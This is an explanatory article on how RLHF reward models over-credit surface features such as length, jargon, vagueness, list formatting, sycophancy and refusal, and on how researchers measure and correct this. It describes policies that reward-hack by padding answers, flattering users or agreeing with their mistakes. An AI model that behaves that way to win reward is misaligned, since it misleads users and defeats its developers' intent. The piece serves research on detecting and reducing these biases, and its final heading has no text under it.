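# Surface features that reward models over-credit: length, confident tone, restated rubrics, plausible reasoning, formatting and refusal

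## What is a reward model, and how does it come to pay for the wrong thing?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. After its initial training, a language model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia. A model that has also been through the later stages of training names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

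Much of that later training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of answers and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The score is an estimate, and its errors are systematic. A reward model often gives credit for certain features that usually accompany good answers, even when the answer is no better. The best-documented are length, a confident or agreeable tone, wording that restates the grading criteria, reasoning that looks plausible but is unsound, familiar formatting, and refusal to answer. Training on such a score tends to produce answers with more of these features.

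### From comparisons to a score

Human feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. Labellers see a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer. The two answers, with the winner labelled, are called a preference pair. Comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts, but they are noisy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some widely used preference data at 60 to 70%, because labellers disagree.

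To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and derives the probability of a preference from the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the answer. For each pair, training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). That loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1. The formula doesn't include the labeller's reasons, so if longer answers win more often in the data, a higher score for length lowers the loss even if labellers preferred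 those answers for other reasons.

Comparisons fix the score only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted preferences. So if a poem scores 7 and an answer to a tax question scores 3, we can't tell from the scores which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift is also harmless in training, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

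The size of the gaps between scores also affects training. Multiplying every score by three keeps the ranking of answers the same but changes the trained policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. The usual test, Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench, counts a win whenever the better answer gets the higher score, by any margin. A reward model could therefore do well on it and still give some feature too large a bonus.

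A second kind of scorer, the LLM judge, needs no preference pairs of its own. It is an existing language model that developers prompt to grade answers, often against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria whose results are added up into a score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report that developers now mostly rely on programs to check answers where they can, as in mathematics and code, and that many have moved to rubric judges for open-ended tasks. But Baldo and colleagues argue that preference-trained models remain useful where it is hard to write down what makes an answer good.

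The two scorers go wrong in somewhat different ways. Nobody wrote down the standards a trained scalar model applies, so developers can only infer them from its scores. A judge uses a written rubric, but the rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and the judge's blind spots and language preferences affect how it applies the rubric. Here, "reward model" refers to both, except where the difference matters.

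### What optimization does with a small bonus

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This changes the output but not the policy's weights.

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's mean more likely. Credit goes to the answer as a whole, so an opening word that happens to appear in the better-scoring answers becomes more likely along with everything else in them.

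Without a constraint, this process can move the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the average reward that training maximises. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller β allows more drift. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use some version of this penalty.

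The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues state as follows:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution reweights answers that the starting model could already give. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same point about an equivalent setting, where the process assigns no probability to answers that the starting model rules out. So a feature has to occur now and then before training can amplify it, which is a weak requirement because language models give some small probability to a very wide range of text.

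Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers open with a compliment but are otherwise just like the rest. The reward model adds an undeserved 0.5 to their scores, and β is 0.1. Each answer with a compliment then becomes e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148, times as likely relative to answers without one. The odds of a compliment rise from 1:9 to 148:9, which raises its share of answers from 10% to about 94%.

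The same bonus would be hard to notice in a single comparison, because a gap of 0.5 between two otherwise equal answers corresponds to a preference of only 62 to 38. But optimization with β at 0.1 puts the compliment in nearly every answer. The effect depends on the ratio of the bonus to β, so with β at 0.5 the compliment would appear in only about 23% of answers.

A large enough bonus will make a feature more common even if the feature makes answers worse. Suppose the compliment lowers quality by 0.3 on the same scale, and the reward model subtracts the full 0.3 but still adds its 0.5 bonus. The net gain is 0.2, so the odds of a compliment grow by a factor of e^2, about 7.4, and the compliment ends up in 45% of answers.

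Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N limits how common a rewarded feature can become. With 16 draws, the chance that at least one answer contains the compliment is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so the compliment can't appear in more than that share of the kept answers, however large its bonus. All of these figures describe idealised cases. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, and real features occur together with others, so the arithmetic explains the mechanism better than it predicts results.

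### Correlation, cause and exploitation

The compliment is an example of a proxy feature, a property of an answer that tends to accompany quality and that raises the reward model's score in its own right. Over-crediting means giving a feature more reward than its contribution to true quality justifies. True quality is whatever the developers want the score to measure, and they can usually estimate it only with stronger or independent judges. A proxy feature may well deserve some credit, since a longer answer, for example, can contain more of what the user needed.

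Reward hacking means raising the score without raising true quality, or while lowering it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower formal definition, under which true quality has to fall. It sorts reward hacking into four levels. At the simplest, the policy only amplifies surface traits such as verbosity, flattery and formatting. At the other extreme, it tampers with the tests or tools that produce the score. Surface-level hacking requires no intent, despite the name; in the example above, reweighting alone produced it.

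Discussions of these features often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a feature correlates with the reward model's score, that it causes the score to rise, and that a model trained on the score learns to use the feature to raise it.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. A researcher scores a few thousand answers with the reward model and finds, for instance, that longer ones score higher. But longer answers may also contain more information, and a reward model that credited only information would produce the same correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example of how such a correlation can mislead a reward model. Length and quality may be correlated because more informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model can then learn length as a feature, and selecting answers by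 its score yields longer answers that are no better.

To show that length itself raises the score, a researcher needs a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in length. If padding also makes the answer less clear, the measured effect combines the effects of length and clarity.

Neither result is enough to predict what training will do. The policy may not exploit a real bonus if the bonus is small relative to β or if the starting model almost never produces the feature. But a reward model can also rely little on a feature in a fixed test set and a good deal in the answers that the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues stress that measured reliance depends on which answers are used to measure it.

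Baldo and colleagues' experiments provide evidence of exploitation, though that evidence has limits. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. Over 200 training steps the reward score kept rising, but the trained model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

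If MindEval is a fair estimate of quality, the run ended in reward hacking, and something in the training clearly favoured "Okay". It is less certain that the reward model gives higher scores for the word itself. Each update rewards a whole answer, so "Okay" may have become common because it appeared in answers with some other trait that scored well. Swapping the opening word in a fixed set of replies and scoring both versions would distinguish between the two explanations.

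The pattern of scores rising while quality falls has been familiar for some time, and Gao and colleagues first measured it carefully in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

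For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the optimized answers are worse than the starting policy's. The researchers chose this form using values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxy models and more data both improved the gold score. In their set-up, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

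This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here, as Lambert points out, the policy gets better at getting reward, even on new prompts, but the reward is the wrong target. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on preference pairs and uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the kind of curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described such methods.

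The 2022 experiment made a large simplification by treating its gold model as right by definition, so it could reveal only the proxy's errors in copying that model. Gao and colleagues identify the source of error this leaves out, which is that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

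## Where does over-crediting come from, and how is it measured?

Labellers may like a feature for its own sake, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then reward it. The model can also learn to reward a feature just because it appears more often in answers that labellers chose for other reasons. In either case, the model may exaggerate the pattern. The two causes look much the same in the training data, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

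### What labellers like

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for labellers' preferences without deciding beforehand which ones to test. For each of seven preference datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. This small neural network redescribes those differences as a short list of readable features. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant. With about four features active per pair, the method achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices.

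Preferences conflict across datasets. Reddit users prefer informal language and jokes, while labellers for the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets mark them down. Visitors to LMArena, a public site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, but HH-RLHF's labellers prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so one reward model may learn from contradictory signals.

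In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when people's preference for a feature leads a reward model to score answers with that feature higher on average. They study sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, but the algebra applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. The result depends only on mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. Each mixed pair has some log-odds that people prefer the answer with the feature. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly and data are unlimited, the reward model gives answers with the feature a higher mean score whenever the average of these log-odds is positive.

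Counting wins can give the wrong sign for the average difference in score. Suppose people compare one flattering answer with each of ten plain ones. 60% prefer the flattering answer to each of the first nine, but only 1% prefer it to the tenth, which is excellent. The flattering answer wins nine of the ten comparisons, but its average log-odds of being preferred are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the plain answers have the higher mean score.

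Developers often check labels by measuring how well labellers agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check can miss a bias shared by people who label under the same conditions. If a whole team is tired and picks whichever answer looks more thorough, its members will agree very well despite the bias.

### Accidents in the pairs

As Movva and colleagues note, a reward model can also learn to reward a feature that didn't influence people's choices. If the more accurate of two chatbots happens to use more headings, labellers who judge on accuracy alone will still choose answers with headings more often.

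The way developers generate answers affects which accidental correlations can appear in the data. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and vary in style, tone and willingness to engage. Answers in another dataset, Community Alignment, came from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values, so style stays fairly constant while the content varies. If paired answers never differ in some feature, the labels contain no information about it. The reward model's treatment of that feature then comes from somewhere else, perhaps from the language model it was built on. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that reward models can inherit irrelevant signals from that starting model and amplify them.

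### Why one rewrite misleads

The simplest measurement is a correlation between the feature and the score. For length, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.47 before correction, on a scale where 1 means that longer answers always score higher. To find how much of that correlation is due to length itself, researchers need counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in length. The obvious way to make a pair is to ask a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, but the model usually changes other things too.

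Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem by testing whether starting with a vowel changes a film review's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When it rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. The first rewrite alone would have made the effect of the typos look like a two-point penalty for an opening vowel.

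The method is to rewrite the answer twice and compare the rewrites. Suppose an answer scores 3.0, a lengthened version scores 3.8, and that version shortened again scores 3.4. Comparing the first two gives a naive effect of 0.8 for length. But the third version is about as short as the original and still scores 0.4 more, because rewriting added polish. The second and third versions both have that polish, so the 0.4 difference between them is the corrected effect of length.

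The correction can be much larger. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of first-person shooter games scored 0.117, its lengthened version 0.155 and the re-shortened version 0.147. Comparing the lengthened version with the re-shortened one instead of the original reduced the apparent effect of length from 0.038 to about 0.007. This is only one answer, but across several leading reward models they also found that comparing average scores of long and short answers gave much larger effects than double rewriting did.

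Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. Rewriting must have the same side effects in both directions, and those side effects must add to the score independently of the feature under test. Either assumption could fail. If lengthening an answer adds 0.2 more to the score through polish than shortening it does, half of the corrected 0.4 in the example above still comes from polish.

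Adding a feature and removing it can also have effects of different sizes, so researchers sometimes test both. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to propose features that might explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. The researchers then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the proposed features, depending on the reward model, changed the score in the expected direction both times. The study used single rewrites, so any general polish from the rewriting would make the first test easier to pass and the second harder.

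### *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from LMArena users. The sycophancy questions were generated to include an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

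GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Three people, four open reward models and three LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 compared the last two versions. The reward models were all trained on the same collection of preference pairs. The researchers counted how often a model chose the version with more of the feature, which they call skew, and how often it disagreed with the human majority, which they call miscalibration.

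On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, against 20.9% for people, so a test that looked only for rates above 50% would miss that they over-credit jargon. They chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

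The researchers then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. Labellers had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it.

Those two imbalances probably have different causes. People preferred structured answers both in the training data and in the counterfactual pairs, where structure was the main difference between the two answers, which suggests that they like structure itself. Answers with more jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data but lost badly in the counterfactual pairs, so they may have won in the training data because the jargon accompanied something else, such as expertise. The comparison is imperfect, though, because different people judged the two sets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a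 feature is easier to notice in isolation. Their prompts also asked for jargon suited to technical readers and then for plain language suited to non-experts, so the two versions differed in intended audience too.

There is also evidence of exaggeration. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The preference for vagueness is especially hard to attribute to the labels. Vagueness was related to people's choices in much the same way in the training data and the counterfactual pairs, yet the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. That preference might come from the starting model, as Yang and colleagues' argument would suggest, but the study didn't test this.

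The human votes in this comparison are noisy. The reported agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or somewhat less if a vote for a tie counts as dissent. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People's overall lean against longer answers is therefore more trustworthy than the majority verdict on any one pair, and some of the measured miscalibration is probably noise in the votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three labellers for that feature were the researchers themselves.

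To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer in training pairs where neither answer had it. They then fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answer, using only 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
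|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Before the training, the reward models did not choose structured or sycophantic responses more often than people did, so the training made them choose such responses too rarely.

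Scores on RewardBench, the standard accuracy test, barely changed. RewardBench was the researchers' only check beyond these pairs, and the training examples came from the same rewriting prompts as the test pairs. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to how GPT-4o adds jargon or vagueness when asked.

### Drift in the policy

None of this shows what a policy will learn. For that, researchers compare how often a feature appears in the policy's answers before and after training. Shapira and colleagues derive the change exactly for the idealised solution given earlier. In the same notation:

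change in the feature's share = Cov(feature, exp(r / β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. If a share p of those answers have the feature, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of exp(r / β) in answers with the feature and in answers without it. In the earlier compliment example, dividing the covariance by the overall average of exp(r / β), 15.7, gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (148 − 1) / 15.7, or about 0.84, which matches the rise from 10% to 94%.

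Covariance ignores causation, so it also covers features that spread only by association, as "Okay" may have done in the counselling experiment. A correlation measured on the policy's own answers may therefore predict drift better than a careful causal estimate, but a developer who wants to repair the reward model needs the causal estimate. To trace drift to a cause, researchers need at least a comparison run. Lamparth and colleagues attributed a shift in their policy to a length penalty because the shift appeared only in training with the penalty.

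Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

Average scores reliably predict whether a feature will spread only when optimization is weak. Suppose that answers without a feature all score 0.5, while answers with it score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The feature lowers the average score, and under weak optimization, with β at 10, it becomes rarer. Under stronger optimization, with β at 1, the rare high scores raise the average of exp(r / β) to 2.47 with the feature, compared with 1.65 without it. The feature therefore spreads, although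 an audit that compared average scores would predict that it becomes rarer.

### What if people want the feature?

People may like lists, in which case a reward model should favour them. This is a fair objection to any test that treats every preference for a feature as a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues address it by comparing the reward models' choices with people's choices on the same pairs. By that standard, the models' strong preference for structure was hardly an error.

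But like RewardBench, this comparison ignores the size of the bonus. Suppose that for every answer in a test, 60% of people prefer the version with a list, so the majority always chooses the list. A reward model that adds 0.4 for lists, which matches a 60 to 40 preference, agrees with the majority on every pair. A model that adds 4 also agrees on every pair, even though that bonus implies that 98% of people prefer lists and would have a far greater effect in training, as calculated earlier.

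People's choices are also a better standard for some features than for others. If readers prefer a list because it is easier to use, that is usually a good enough reason to score it higher. But if they prefer an answer because it endorses their mistake, a reward model that correctly learns their preference still over-credits agreement if the developers wanted accuracy. Whether a preference is an error therefore depends on what the score is for, and developers have to decide that before they can measure over-crediting.

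### Holding quality fixed

A counterfactual pair is evidence of over-crediting only if the two versions are equally good, meaning they make the same claims, right or wrong, and are equally complete and easy to use. Someone other than the reward model has to check this, because a rewrite can change other things even when the writer is told not to change them. Yang and colleagues formally define the goal as a score that is statistically independent of features irrelevant to quality, but someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. They include length, which is irrelevant if it comes from padding, but an extra step can improve a proof by making it easier to follow.

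Some features can't be changed without changing something else. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. Because the original had no sentiment to reverse, the result asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A refusal can't contain the same help as an answer that complies, and fixing an unsound step in an argument also makes the argument better.

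In such cases researchers can lower quality on purpose and check that the score falls. The vagueness pairs are best read as this kind of test, since replacing specific claims with broad ones usually makes an answer to a technical question worse. A higher score for the vague version is then a mistake, but the pair can't show whether the reward model favors breadth or fails to detect the missing detail.

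## Do reward models still favour longer answers?

Reward models from around 2023 strongly favoured longer answers. Some newer ones still do, while others score long answers lower, even correct ones, probably in part because developers tried to remove the old bias.

### How much of the early gain came from length

Researchers had long noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but most treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement in reward came from the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one meant to be better and the other worse. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from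 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bin. Suppose 100-token answers average 0 and 200-token answers average 0.8, before and after training. If training moves every answer from 100 to 200 tokens, the average score rises by 0.8 but no bin improves, so the whole gain comes from length. In the real data, improvement within bins made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

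These percentages are rough. On WebGPT, few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so there was little to compare. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15%. Stack's answers were already near the length limit, so training had less room to lengthen them. The method also counts any useful information that the longer answers added as an effect of length.

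In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long. The researchers set L at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, then used language models in place of human labellers to compare the resulting answers with the starting model's. As a control, they also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

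| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A preference for length among the simulated labellers could explain at most part of the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than training on length did, but they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate of the model trained on length fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward that ignores content can therefore improve answers, at least by these labellers' standards, so a trained model's win over its starting model is weak evidence that the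 reward model recognises quality.

### A small imbalance and a strong preference

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar pattern in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Its scores for 4,000 answers correlated strongly with answer length.

The labels in Singhal and colleagues' datasets favoured length only slightly. The longer answer won 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But when reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT, where the labels favoured length least.

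To find out why, they tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. It had almost no confidence about most pairs. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Length was an easy pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard to predict. On WebGPT, the model predicted people's choices correctly only 61.5% of the time.

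### Newer models can penalise length

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. One was a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four were among the strongest available. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words.

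The study measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, first using a concise correct answer and then a verbose one. The concise correct answers and the incorrect ones were about equally long, so the first comparison mainly tests whether the model recognises correct mathematics. If verbosity makes no difference, the model should do equally well in the second.

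The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with concise answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. It would therefore score well on any benchmark where correct answers are longer. Several newer models showed the opposite bias. They did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

Each verbose answer was a single rewrite, so the model that wrote it may also have added a mistake or made the solution harder to follow. Either would partly justify a lower score. But if the expanded solution was still correct, it should have scored higher than a wrong one.

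On RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench, length still correlated positively with score. The rank correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that overcorrected on mathematics. A model can overcorrect and still show a positive correlation, because longer answers in a benchmark may be better answers. Pooling different prompts can also create a correlation. If answers to legal questions are long and score about 3, while replies to greetings are short and score about 1, length and score will correlate strongly across the whole set, even if length has no effect among answers to the same prompt. As explained earlier, a difference in score between prompts does not affect training.

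Comparing answers to the same prompt is more informative. When the researchers scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The 2023 figures were 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different, so the drop is not a clean measure of progress, but length seems to have much less influence on best-of-N selection with these reward models.

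Other recent models still favour length, including the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) aims to correct length bias, among other biases. Bu, Huo and colleagues report in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that policies in preliminary experiments learned to exploit length with only some combinations of model and dataset.

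### How curated data can reverse the bias

*One Bias After Another* attributes the reversal to curation, because the newer models' developers had chosen training data to stop the models from favouring verbose answers. The study compared finished models that also differed in other ways, so it could not isolate the effect of curation. Earlier experiments with balanced data tested this effect more directly.

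To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length and deleted examples until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score then fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. Bu and colleagues also balanced WebGPT and got a correlation of −0.11. The policy they trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning.

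Balancing a dataset so that longer answers win half the time can overcorrect for length. Suppose longer answers usually contain more useful information, which adds 0.4 to their log-odds of winning. Balancing makes their overall log-odds 0, so a reward model that gives proper credit for the information can fit the labels only by subtracting 0.4 for length. Given two equally informative answers, it would then favour the shorter one by 60 to 40. Removing more of the pairs won by long answers would strengthen this penalty.

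Balancing doesn't always reduce the correlation with length by much. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also lowered accuracy in predicting preferences on all three datasets, to just 52.6% on WebGPT. But lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a worse training signal. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, yet the simulated labellers preferred the policy trained on the balanced reward model to the standard policy 57% of the time. The balanced policy also wrote shorter answers than the starting model.

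### Is length a spurious feature?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model should give any weight to length. Yang and colleagues class it as a feature with no causal effect on true reward. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee also try to separate verbosity from quality by training on counterfactual pairs. Human comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues support this view, since people usually chose the shorter answer when length was the main difference between the two.

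Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. A user may want a full answer when asking for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, but a direct one when asking what makes garlic taste spicy. The researchers therefore expect that applying the same length correction to every prompt will remove some credit that answers deserve.

Two corrections for length bias both lowered accuracy on WebGPT. It fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with balancing, and to 57.9% with the method from *ODIN* (2024), which trains separate scores for length and quality. On pairs classed as length-sensitive, the failure rate rose from 19% to about 45% with either method. On length-neutral pairs, it fell from 64% to between 37% and 39%.

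Bu and colleagues conclude that both methods overcorrect, but their test may exaggerate the problem. They classified pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, which doesn't show whether a question called for detail. If the longer answer won in most of the length-sensitive pairs, any reward model that relies less on length will tend to do worse on them. The drop in overall accuracy is also ambiguous, since some labellers may have chosen long answers because they looked thorough.

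Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the longer answer won 58% of their test pairs, and that a model could get all of those right by comparing lengths, without understanding the answers. They therefore accept lower accuracy on those pairs to remove this shortcut. But they doubt that human preferences are completely independent of length, since thorough answers tend to be longer and users sometimes ask for detail.

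Much of the preference for longer answers may be a preference for more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer written out three times, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. When the researchers varied only the level of detail they asked for, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

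GPT-4's preferences therefore depended on more than word count, but a judge can still over-credit information that the user doesn't need. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question, so an irrelevant fact can score as high as a useful one. In one of their examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a long answer while people chose a concise one. The experiments tested a prompted judge, so they don't show that a trained scalar model would mark down repetition.

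Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different sets of answers. When two answers are equally clear and have the same content, the longer one deserves no extra credit. But among ordinary answers, longer ones may tend to be better. If so, a correction that forces the correlation between length and score to zero penalises useful detail along with padding.

### How the corrections work

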